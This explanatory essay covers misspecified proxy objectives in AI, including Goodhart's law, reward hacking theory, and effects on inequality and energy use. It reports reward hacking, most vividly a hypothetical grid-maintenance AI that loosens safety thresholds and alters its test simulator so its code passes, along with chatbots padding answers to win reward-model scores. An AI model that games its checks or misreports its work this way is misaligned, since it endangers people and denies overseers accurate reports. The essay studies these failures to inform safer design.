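# Misspecified proxy objectives in AI and their effects on inequality and resource use

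## What a proxy objective is and whom its errors can affect

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that stands in for something people want but cannot easily measure. Governments and firms used proxies long before computers existed. Nearly every AI system depends on one, because machine learning adjusts a program to improve a number that somebody has chosen, such as clicks, money spent, a test score or an approval rating. If that number only loosely tracks what people want, it can keep rising while things it doesn't measure get worse, such as the welfare of a particular group or the amount of energy, water and computing power the system uses.

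A school system might judge each school by how many pupils score above a pass mark. Parents and officials want children to learn, and the pass count serves as a proxy for learning because it can be tabulated. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, describe the incentive this creates under laws such as the American No Child Left Behind Act of 2001. A teacher who wants to raise the count will give extra attention to pupils close to the mark. She has little reason to spend that time on pupils who will pass anyway or who have almost no chance of passing. Neal and Schanzenbach suggest that where officials set the mark determines which children get teachers' time. The weakest pupils can lose out even if nobody cheats or wishes them ill.

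A feed that ranks videos by clicks has the same structure. The company wants to show people videos they will be glad to have watched, and clicks are easy to count. According to YouTube's post *On YouTube's recommendation system*, the company had learned by 2011 that a click does not mean much watching. In the post's example, a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match clicks on several promising thumbnails but finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match, and each disappointing video still gains a click. In 2012 the company added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. But people also stay up late watching things they later regret, so the company asks viewers for star ratings and counts as "valued watchtime" only the time spent on videos that earn four or five stars. Viewers don't rate everything they watch, so a trained model predicts the missing ratings.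 The predicted ratings are also a proxy, though probably a better one than clicks.

Other platforms work similarly. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users can steer in their own words, describes most social media platforms as ranking posts by predicted engagement, the estimated chance that a user will click, watch or comment. PPC Land, a trade outlet, reported that the ranking code X (formerly Twitter) released in January 2026 does the same. Platforms use engagement because it is easy to measure, according to a researcher who studied X's feed and is quoted in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

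### The basic terms

The true objective is what a system's designers, or the people it affects, actually want, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. These groups can want different things, as a platform's owner and its users can. The proxy objective is the measurable quantity that the system optimises instead. Engineers don't pick proxies at random, and the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires a proxy to correlate with the true objective across the situations that some existing way of behaving leads to. Clicks probably met that standard. But optimisation searches for new behaviour, and nobody has checked whether the correlation holds in the situations that behaviour leads to.

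Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy and the true objective that makes them rank some outcomes differently. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the reward is the score the program receives. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also uses ranking as the test. A difference in scores alone is not misspecification. Fahrenheit and Celsius, for example, give different numbers for the same day but put all days in the same order, so either scale can be used to find the warmest day.

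Reward hacking is raising the proxy score in a way that fails or harms the true objective. So misspecification describes a pair of yardsticks, while hacking is something a system does when it optimises the wrong one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the connection exact. Call a system's rule for choosing actions a policy, π, and write J(π) for the total reward it can expect. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies such that

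J_proxy(π₁) < J_proxy(π₂) and J_true(π₁) > J_true(π₂).

A switch from π₁ to π₂ then looks like progress but does harm. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic, the pair of objectives is hackable: cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If the robot also earns points for the bedroom, no such reversal exists. Leaving something out is roughly safe when everything missing matters less, taken together, than any single thing that remains. That condition is hard to meet in tasks much more complicated than this one.

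A hackable proxy need not lead to harm in practice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that when a proxy is hackable, the policy a system ends up with may still be beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, trace it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in 1975. Central banks had targeted monetary quantities that had a stable relationship to inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. The popular wording comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Thomas and Uminsky expect AI to worsen the problem because training a neural network, by definition, turns a measure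 into a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it harms that goal.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts misspecified rewards into three kinds, using the example of a city where an AI system controls some of the cars. The city wants short journeys and low carbon emissions. Acceleration raises emissions, so the true reward subtracts points for both travel time and acceleration.

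The designers may get the weights wrong. For example, the score may include everything the city cares about but give acceleration too small a penalty, so emissions count for too little. Some errors of this kind do no harm. If the rooms in the robot's house are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 and the robot earns one point for each, the proxy never reverses the owner's preferences. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy does reverse them, because the attic and bedroom together earn two points but are worth 2.5, while the kitchen earns one point but is worth 3.

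Or they may use the wrong concept. Congestion can mean long average travel times or low average speeds, and the two sound interchangeable. Imagine ten cars on a highway at 100 km/h and an eleventh waiting on a ramp. If it merges, let's say all eleven drop to 90. If it never merges, the average speed of the eleven is about 91, which is higher, and the driver on the ramp never gets home. (In the simulations of Pan and colleagues, larger models did find this trick.)

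The remaining kind is wrong scope, where the measure is sound but covers too small an area or too short a period. Monitoring every road is expensive, so the city monitors only its highways. A system scored only on highway congestion can improve its score by pushing congestion onto local streets.

The side-street case also illustrates three terms for what a proxy misses. Quiet on the side street is an unmentioned attribute, one that matters to the true objective but does not appear in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe designers leaving out features that seem irrelevant and later prove important. The extra traffic is a side effect, a change in the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, observe that an objective written for one task is in effect indifferent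 to the rest of the environment, including parts that may be harmful to change. For residents who had no say in how the city manages traffic, the noise is an externality, a cost or benefit to people who took no part in the decision.

### How a proxy can widen inequality

A bad proxy might hurt everyone about equally, or hurt the rich more. It increases inequality only if the loss falls more heavily on people who already have less, which can happen in at least three ways.

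In the simplest case, the proxy leaves out some people's interests, as with the pupil far below the pass mark and the driver on the ramp. The omission can also be hard to see, because people want different things from the same system. Pan and colleagues consider a program that gives insulin to a patient with diabetes and is designed only to minimise health risk. That may suit a well-insured patient. A poorer patient may prefer the treatment plan with the lowest expected cost, counting hospital visits, but the score does not include cost.

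A proxy can also cover everybody but measure some people less accurately. The inaccuracy often comes from the target variable, the quantity that a predictive system learns to predict. Thomas and Uminsky describe a case in which researchers looked for the items in medical records that best predict a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies ranked near the top, though none of them makes sense as a cause. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and been given the billing code for a stroke, which is different from who had had one. Getting that code depends on insurance, time off work, childcare, and whether the doctor's biases prevent a correct diagnosis. A hospital that used such a model to allocate preventive care would tend to overlook people who rarely see a doctor. Arrests are a similarly flawed measure of crime, since they depend on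 where the police go as well as where people commit crimes.

Finally, some people can game the measure more easily than others. Here people game the measure in response to the system, whereas reward hacking usually refers to the system's own behaviour. Thomas and Uminsky describe markets in fake reviews and fake followers, which sellers and publishers use to climb the rankings. A small business that can't afford them, or won't buy them, ranks lower. They also describe honest teachers who inherit a class whose previous teacher altered the test scores. When the scores fall back to normal, the new teacher appears to have failed and may lose her job. Gaming sometimes also harms people who aren't competing. When England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff.

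### How a proxy can increase resource use

One way a proxy objective can cause harm is by leaving out something that matters. If a team scores its model only on accuracy, it will choose a slightly more accurate version even if that version uses ten times the electricity. The score also leaves out the water used to cool the data centre, unless someone adds it.

In the other case, the proxy itself rewards consumption. Makers of chatbots commonly have people compare pairs of answers, then use those comparisons to train a reward model, which is a model that learns from human or machine judgements to score another model's outputs during training. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. Wang and colleagues list verbosity among the standard failures of this method. Approved answers tend to be longer, so the chatbot learns to pad. A language model uses computation to produce every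 word, so padding takes energy as well as the reader's time. This extra consumption is how the chatbot gets a higher score, whereas it is only a side effect when the proxy merely leaves out resource use.

Including resource use in the objective helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. Total consumption is the consumption per use multiplied by the number of uses, and people tend to use a system more when each use takes fewer resources. If the energy per answer halves and people then ask three times as many questions, total energy use rises by half. Economists call this growth in use a rebound effect. It can cancel some of the saving, all of it or, as in this example, more than all of it.

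### Two meanings of "scale"

People who warn that these problems will grow with scale may mean either of two things. One is that optimisers will become more capable. Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of policies a system can effectively search, which depends on its model size, training length, available actions and what it can observe. A system with more optimisation power may find ways to raise the score that a weaker one would never find, so the kind of harm can change. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and that catastrophic ones would come from extraordinary competence.

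Wider deployment can also increase the harm, even if the system becomes no more capable. A mediocre model that slightly underestimates the medical needs of poor patients does a little harm in one clinic but a lot across a thousand. Greater capability and wider deployment often occur together, and Wang and colleagues mention them together, but they call for different evidence and remedies. Limiting a system's capabilities does not fix a crude scoring rule that an entire industry has adopted.

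### The claim and the evidence it needs

The claim that misspecified proxies will worsen inequality and environmental strain as AI grows has three links:

- proxies fail under optimisation;
- the loss falls on particular people or particular resources;
- both the failure and the loss grow with capability and with scale of use.

All three claims have to hold, because someone could accept that proxies fail and still think that designers usually notice and fix them, or that the losses are spread too evenly to affect inequality.

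No single kind of evidence covers all three links. Under stated assumptions, theory can prove that a proxy must fail and who must bear the loss, but it can't establish that a real system meets those assumptions. Experiments that hold the proxy fixed and vary the optimiser can test the first link and the capability half of the third, but they usually take place in a simulated world where the researchers wrote the true objective. Audits of systems in use provide evidence on the second link by comparing how different groups fare, though unequal results may have causes other than the proxy. Measurements of energy, water and computing show how much a system consumes, but researchers can attribute that consumption to the proxy only by comparing the system with one that has a different objective. A case report can establish that a failure happened outside the laboratory and sometimes who was harmed,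 but not how common such failures are. Projections address the third link most directly, but they are only as good as their assumptions about demand, efficiency and how people respond.

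## Theory: what happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Many of the things people value compete for limited resources, such as money, time or space on a screen. A program scored on only some of these things can raise its score by taking resources away from the others, even if those others don't directly affect the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, gives a simple mathematical model of this process, which later work has extended and criticised.

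### The model

The world has L attributes that people care about, and one of these can be the welfare of a particular person. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one per attribute. People's utility, U, goes up whenever one attribute goes up and the others stay the same.

A resource constraint and a lower bound on each attribute limit which states are possible. The resource constraint is c(s) ≤ 0, where the cost c of a state s also increases with every attribute. Once resources run out, increasing one attribute means decreasing another.

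The designers can't write down U, so they give the system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes and increases with each of those J. The rest are the unmentioned attributes. The system then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model doesn't specify how the system searches, so its results hold for any algorithm that reaches that maximum.

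If the process settles, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its lower bound. When one of these attributes is above its bound, the system can lower it slightly without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on it. This frees resources that the system can use to increase an attribute the proxy does include, which raises the proxy. The system therefore hasn't reached the highest possible score, so the process can't settle there.

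A system that optimises the proxy will give up a large amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, so the argument holds whatever the exchange rate between them. The argument requires that every attribute use resources. If diversity on a feed used no resources, or brought in revenue, cutting it would free up nothing and the proof would fail.

Minimising the unmentioned attributes isn't always bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may even be the best one available, for example if people care very little about those attributes.

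### A content feed in numbers

Their example is a content feed whose designer cares about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard. The designer uses A + B as the proxy.

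Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the feed starts with a chronological or random ranking, which gives it high diversity and well-being, but they don't specify starting values. For illustration, we assume that it starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), that no attribute can fall below 0, and that A stays equal to B and C to D throughout. Other starting values or another path would give different numbers.

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy, A + B | Utility |
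|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The feed had neglected revenue and engagement, so raising them at first increases utility from 18 to 20, the highest value the constraint allows. After that, each further gain in revenue or engagement is smaller than the loss it causes elsewhere. At (7, 7, 1, 1), a small increase in revenue reduces diversity by about seven times as much, and the system still makes the trade. Utility drops below its starting value once A and B pass about 6.7. By then the proxy has made roughly 90 per cent of its total gain, so a manager who watched only the proxy would have seen steady improvement.

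Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes the proxy includes.

### When the loss has no limit

The paper's main theorem concerns a more extreme outcome, in which optimising the proxy pushes utility below any chosen level. The theorem depends on a condition about the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds. For every choice of u, this set must be compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than u.

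Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to the following. For any utility level u, any proxy of the kind described above and any attribute that the proxy leaves out, if the attribute's lower bound is low enough, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or lower.

The result follows from compactness, which guarantees that one of the states with utility of at least u has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, lowering an attribute the proxy omits and spending the freed resources on one it includes produces a state with a higher proxy score. The new state's utility must therefore be below u. A system that keeps raising the proxy towards its maximum will eventually pass the highest score possible with utility of at least u, and from then on its utility will stay below u. Only a lower bound on the omitted attribute could prevent the reduction, so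 the theorem requires that bound to be low.

Compactness may sound exotic, but it follows from something fairly ordinary. Define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained by raising it slightly, divided by the resources this uses up:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂c/∂sᵢ).

If diminishing returns or rising costs make sensitivity fall towards zero as each attribute grows, compactness holds, given a few technical conditions on U and c.

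The loss in the feed example is limited because the constraint uses squares. A diversity of −3 would use as many resources as a diversity of 3, so the system would gain nothing by going below zero. The theorem assumes that resource use always rises with each attribute, which isn't true here for negative values. From a starting value of 18, the loss is at most about 3.9 points, no matter how low the bounds are.

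### Neth's objections and his replacement conditions

Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts the result about lower bounds but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies do harm. His example is a world with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below 0, utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Optimising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a utility of about 4.25.

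Whether this result is bad depends on the starting point. From (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25. From (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25, so the proxy has done some good even though it has eliminated beauty. Compactness holds in both cases, but the proxy does no harm in the second because beauty can't fall any further. If beauty could fall to −5, the system would lower it that far to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and utility would be about −0.7. So the theorem establishes that a proxy would do harm if the lower bounds were low enough, and anyone applying it to a real system has to show that they are.

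Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower bound. If utility can never go below some number m, then setting u equal to m makes every state count as good enough. The collection then contains everything the resource constraint allows, which extends downwards without limit. But proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by using an S-shaped function to squeeze x + y into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The optimiser still ends up in the same corner and people still prefer (3, 3), but compactness no longer holds.

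I think both objections succeed against the claim that the loss is arbitrarily large. They are much less effective against the more modest claim that optimising an incomplete proxy often ends badly, which Neth defends with two conditions of his own.

Minimal Balance holds if, in every state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound. Optimising the proxy puts every unmentioned attribute at its lower bound, so it can't reach the best state when Minimal Balance holds. This conclusion is weak because optimising the proxy can still improve on the present state. In the happiness and beauty example, Minimal Balance holds, but optimising the proxy from (2, 2) still increases true utility.

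Actual Balance is a stronger condition that depends on the starting point. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is now above its lower bound and every possible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the present. In that case, optimizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start. The condition holds from (3, 3), because the present is worth 6 and a world with no beauty is worth at most 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

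The content feed also satisfies Actual Balance. With no diversity, the best possible mix of the other three attributes is worth 17.3, less than the starting feed's 18. But if the feed had started at (2, 2, 2, 2), with a utility of 8, the same crude proxy would have raised its utility to 14.1. So the case against a proxy depends partly on how good things already are. Neth finds it plausible that the world is at least somewhat well-rounded, though this needs checking for each system.

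He also separates two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best possible state and the one the proxy leads to, while actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting state and the one the proxy leads to. From (2, 2), the ideal loss is about 2.4 and the actual loss is −0.25, which is a gain. Even though the proxy beats doing nothing, it would be better to find out what people really want and optimise that instead, as long as doing so loses less than 2.4.

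All of these results describe where optimisation ends up if it continues to the maximum. As Neth points out, working out how quickly it gets there would require further assumptions about the path. On the path in the table, a feed with a proxy score of 9 is better than it was at the start and one with a score of 13.5 is worse, but we can't determine from the theorems which of the two a real platform resembles. The model also doesn't include capability, so the natural expectation that a stronger optimiser would go further along the path in the same time is an empirical claim.

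### Errors other than omission

A proxy can include every attribute people care about and still be unsafe if it trades them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that some proxy of this kind leads to a utility of η or less if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier has utility that low. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which nothing can improve unless something else gets worse.

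In the content feed, (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier because all the resources have gone into revenue, but its utility is only 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes but weights revenue a hundred times as heavily as the others would lead to a utility of about 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 from the proxy that left out two attributes. The theorem establishes that such a proxy exists, not that designers would choose it. A hundredfold error in a weight seems unlikely if anybody is checking the weights, and perhaps less unlikely if a neural network has learned them.

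A proxy can also reward something that people want only as a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will keep cooking them when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

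They construct an example in which this error is severe. It has three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, an intermediate step with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward, M. In the ordinary state and at the intermediate step, the system can stay or try to move on. Leaving the ordinary state succeeds only with a small probability, ε. Moving on from the intermediate step always leads to the goal. From the goal, the system always returns straight to the ordinary state.

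Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A system that always tries to move on spends most of its time waiting, but it reaches the goal often enough to average about 0.97 true reward per step. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate step 5 points, a twentieth of the goal's value. Moving on earns about 1.03 proxy points per step, while staying at the intermediate step forever earns 5. The system therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

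To make this precise, Marklund and colleagues define the value of a state as the future reward one can expect from it, relative to the average. They say that a proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, after any shifting and rescaling, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value.

They prove that, for any fixed minimum β above zero, a system that maximises the proxy gets the worst possible average reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

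Common methods of learning from human feedback can produce this error. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they often prefer the one that seems likely to lead to a good outcome, but the standard algorithm assumes they are judging only what happens in the clips. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps from the same state and take future reward into account, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals value, up to a constant. The algorithm therefore learns only how useful states are as means to later reward.

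The theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states can't be visited often and some promising but unrewarding states are easy to stay in. They give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that has learned to value those first short successes could repeat them indefinitely, since a cured patient leaves and earns it no more points. They acknowledge that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this, though the system might then get stuck on a different intermediate step. They also concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice.

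### How much a safe objective would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and the same two colleagues ask more generally how much information about people's preferences a consequentialist objective must contain before a very capable system can safely maximise it. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes and ignores how the system brought them about.

They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold V† that lies between two baselines. The first is the best expected result from a system that knows nothing about its environment or what people want. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best expected result from a system that knows its environment thoroughly but optimises an objective unrelated to what people want. They assume this is much worse, because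 a capable system would rearrange the world to pursue an arbitrary goal.

They then prove that a proxy can meet the threshold only if

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true objective. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable system optimises an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart its two arguments are when treated as probabilities. It grows as the arbitrary optimiser's results approach zero. Each outcome has some chance that a capable system could bring it about, averaged over the environments the system might face, and p is the highest of these averages.

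The factor 1/p arises because the designers fix the objective before the system learns which outcomes are possible. Any safe outcome they identify may turn out to be impossible, so they need to identify many. If each outcome has a one in a thousand chance of being possible, they need to identify roughly a thousand.

The bound can be easy or hard to meet, depending on the values put into it. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person who chooses between two options conveys at most one bit, so supplying them would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which a large company could collect. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for an AI system that writes and runs a company's software, where specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient list might contain millions or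 billions of outcomes. The disagreement is about how rare acceptable outcomes are among everything a capable optimiser might produce, which the theorem doesn't determine.

It also rests on strong assumptions:

- The designers fix the objective once, in advance.
- The system knows its environment and finds the policy that maximises the proxy.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other.

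The independence assumption is the hardest to believe. Anyone who knows that a one-hour blackout is bad can infer that a two-hour blackout is bad. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and independence holds only between groups. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, which leaves 1/p about as large as before. Still, neither version includes much of the structure in human preferences, and a few general rules might exclude a vast number of bad outcomes.

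Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and equipment shuts down to prevent damage. The system loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes raise the risk of a serious blackout. Designers could forbid both after seeing them, and Marklund and colleagues agree that no particular failure is inevitable, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

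They also prove a more hopeful result, that some proxies containing very little information can still do better than the uninformed baseline if optimisation is sufficiently limited. But they prove only that a suitable proxy and limit exist, and give no procedure for finding either. They leave open what happens when designers keep updating the objective, and what happens when a system stops learning before release, as many do now, and so isn't explicitly optimising anything once in use.

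### Changing the proxy along the way

Designers revise their objectives in practice, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model to allow this. At regular intervals, a person checks the state of the world and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. Without further assumptions, this doesn't help, because the system might destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain before anyone can react. The safest choice is therefore to switch it off immediately.

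They therefore assume that the system doesn't waste resources, so whatever it takes from unmentioned attributes goes into mentioned ones. The designers can then guarantee some improvement by building the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, letting the system run briefly, and choosing the attributes again. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

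In the feed example, revenue and engagement have twice the sensitivity of diversity and well-being at (3, 3, 6, 6), so under this rule A + B is the right proxy to start with. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, so no two-attribute proxy is guaranteed to help further, and the designers should stop. If they can also hold the unmentioned attributes constant, as penalties for side effects aim to do, they can reach the best possible state by using a version of the rule that pairs the most sensitive attributes with the least sensitive ones.

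Neth doubts that anyone could follow such a rule. The proxy may need to include different attributes at different times, so all of them must be measurable, and people usually turn to proxies because some aren't. Working out sensitivities also requires knowing how much each attribute adds to true utility. The feed's designers left out community well-being because they couldn't measure it, so they can't tell whether they have reached (5, 5, 5, 5). Holding unmentioned attributes constant is difficult for the same reason. The convergence result also assumes compactness, which Neth has already rejected.

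He prefers a less ambitious approach that he calls "chill optimization". Designers use the best proxy they have, stop when things start getting worse, and look for a better one. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but even this can be hard to tell, because the damage may be delayed, or utility may be falling for unrelated reasons while optimizing the proxy is still helping. The approach also assumes that the system will let people switch it off.

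### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a stopping rule that doesn't require observing true utility during training. The rule is based on a geometric picture in which each policy is a point. The point's coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The set of all policies forms a solid shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and total reward increases as the point moves in that direction.

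Suppose the proxy points due east and the true objective points 60 degrees north of east. The system heads east, raising both rewards, until it hits a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. It can still raise the proxy by sliding south-east along the wall, but each unit of distance raises the proxy by about 0.71 units and lowers the true reward by about 0.26. Optimizing the same proxy can therefore help for a while and then do harm.

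The designers may know only that the true direction is at most an angle θ away from the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if θ is correct, the system can avoid any decline in true reward by stopping as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the proxy's size. In the example, the proxy has size 1 and θ is 60°, so the threshold is 0.87. The system gains 1 per unit on its way east but would gain only 0.71 along the wall, so it stops at the wall.

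They tested the rule in 30,400 runs on small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated environments. The true rewards were random, and each proxy mixed the true reward with another random reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the runs. The early-stopping rule prevented all of these declines, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses this reward because it stops whenever any objective within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the true one would have kept rising.

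The 19.3 per cent figure shows that proxies do not always turn harmful, but it isn't an estimate for real systems, whose proxies are not random mixtures. The worlds in the experiment were also small enough to analyse fully. In larger ones, approximating how often a policy takes each action may require a lot of computation and give noisy results.

The rule replaces continuous measurement of true utility with a single number, θ. If θ is too large, the system stops too soon and loses value, while a value that's too small can, in the worst case, lead to as much harm as having no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or by asking experts to judge the true reward directly. Expert judgement could work for harms that the experts know to look for. But if they overlook the same attribute as the designers did, their estimate of θ may be too small,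 in which case the system will run for too long.

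## Theory: who bears the loss

Neth points out that different attributes in the previous section's model can stand for the well-being of different people. The theorem about omitted attributes then implies that, under the model's assumptions, the people whom the proxy leaves out end up as badly off as they can be.

Neth compares this to bargaining. The attributes are like agents who must divide a fixed stock of resources, and the proxy is like a deal that only some of them negotiated. He finds it plausible that the best deal for everyone would leave something for the agents who were left out.

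### Four groups instead of four attributes

In this version of the content feed example, the four numbers measure the welfare of four equally large groups of people. The proxy includes groups A and B and omits C and D. The starting values, (3, 3, 6, 6), and the limits stay the same.

The Gini coefficient is a common measure of inequality. For n groups of equal size, with welfare x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄, it is

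G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄).

The coefficient is 0 when all groups are equally well off. With four groups, it reaches 0.75 when one group has everything. At the start, the differences add up to 24 and the denominator is 2 × 16 × 4.5 = 144, so the coefficient is 0.17.

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Total welfare | Worst-off group | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
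| 6.32 | 3.16 | 19.0 | 3.16 | 0.17 |
| 6.5 | 2.78 | 18.6 | 2.78 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The optimisation first narrows inequality and then widens it. The proxy counts the welfare of groups A and B, who start out worse off, so raising it closes the gap, but nothing in the proxy stops the optimisation at equality. Anyone who checked the feed early on would have found that inequality was falling. If the proxy had counted C and D instead, inequality would have grown from the start.

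The coefficient also doesn't depend on which groups are better off. In the third row, it is the same as at the start and total welfare is higher, but C and D have lost almost half of their welfare.

A floor under each group's welfare makes a large difference. If no group could fall below 2, the process would end with A and B at 6.78 and a coefficient of 0.27. A and B would each be only 0.29 lower than in the last row.

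These numbers are illustrative and are not findings about any platform. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, the attributes are sources of utility for a single principal, the person whom the system serves. Treating the attributes as groups of people requires a common scale for different people's welfare, and Neth notes that this assumes a solution to a hard philosophical problem. Using the Gini coefficient also requires that scale to have a meaningful zero.

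### How pooled preferences can hide a minority

Chatbot developers rarely decide explicitly which groups' preferences to count. They fit one reward model to all the raters' choices, which can hide the preferences of a minority with a lot at stake, even though the method seems to include everyone.

Suppose a chatbot can include or leave out a piece of advice. Including it makes 60 per cent of users better off by 1 unit and 40 per cent worse off by 3. Average welfare falls by 0.6, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. But if everyone votes for the answer that is better for them, the advice wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The standard reward model, known as Bradley–Terry, assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer a to answer b is

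e^r(a) ÷ (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where r is the reward. The best fit therefore gives the answer with the advice a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The lead would be the same if the minority lost 300, because a vote records which answer a person prefers but not by how much.

Training can then turn a 60 per cent majority for one answer into a chatbot that gives that answer almost every time. The usual method maximises reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the odds that the trained chatbot includes the advice are (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β at 0.1, it includes the advice about 98 per cent of the time.

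Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this problem more generally. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's income. In their hypothetical case, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

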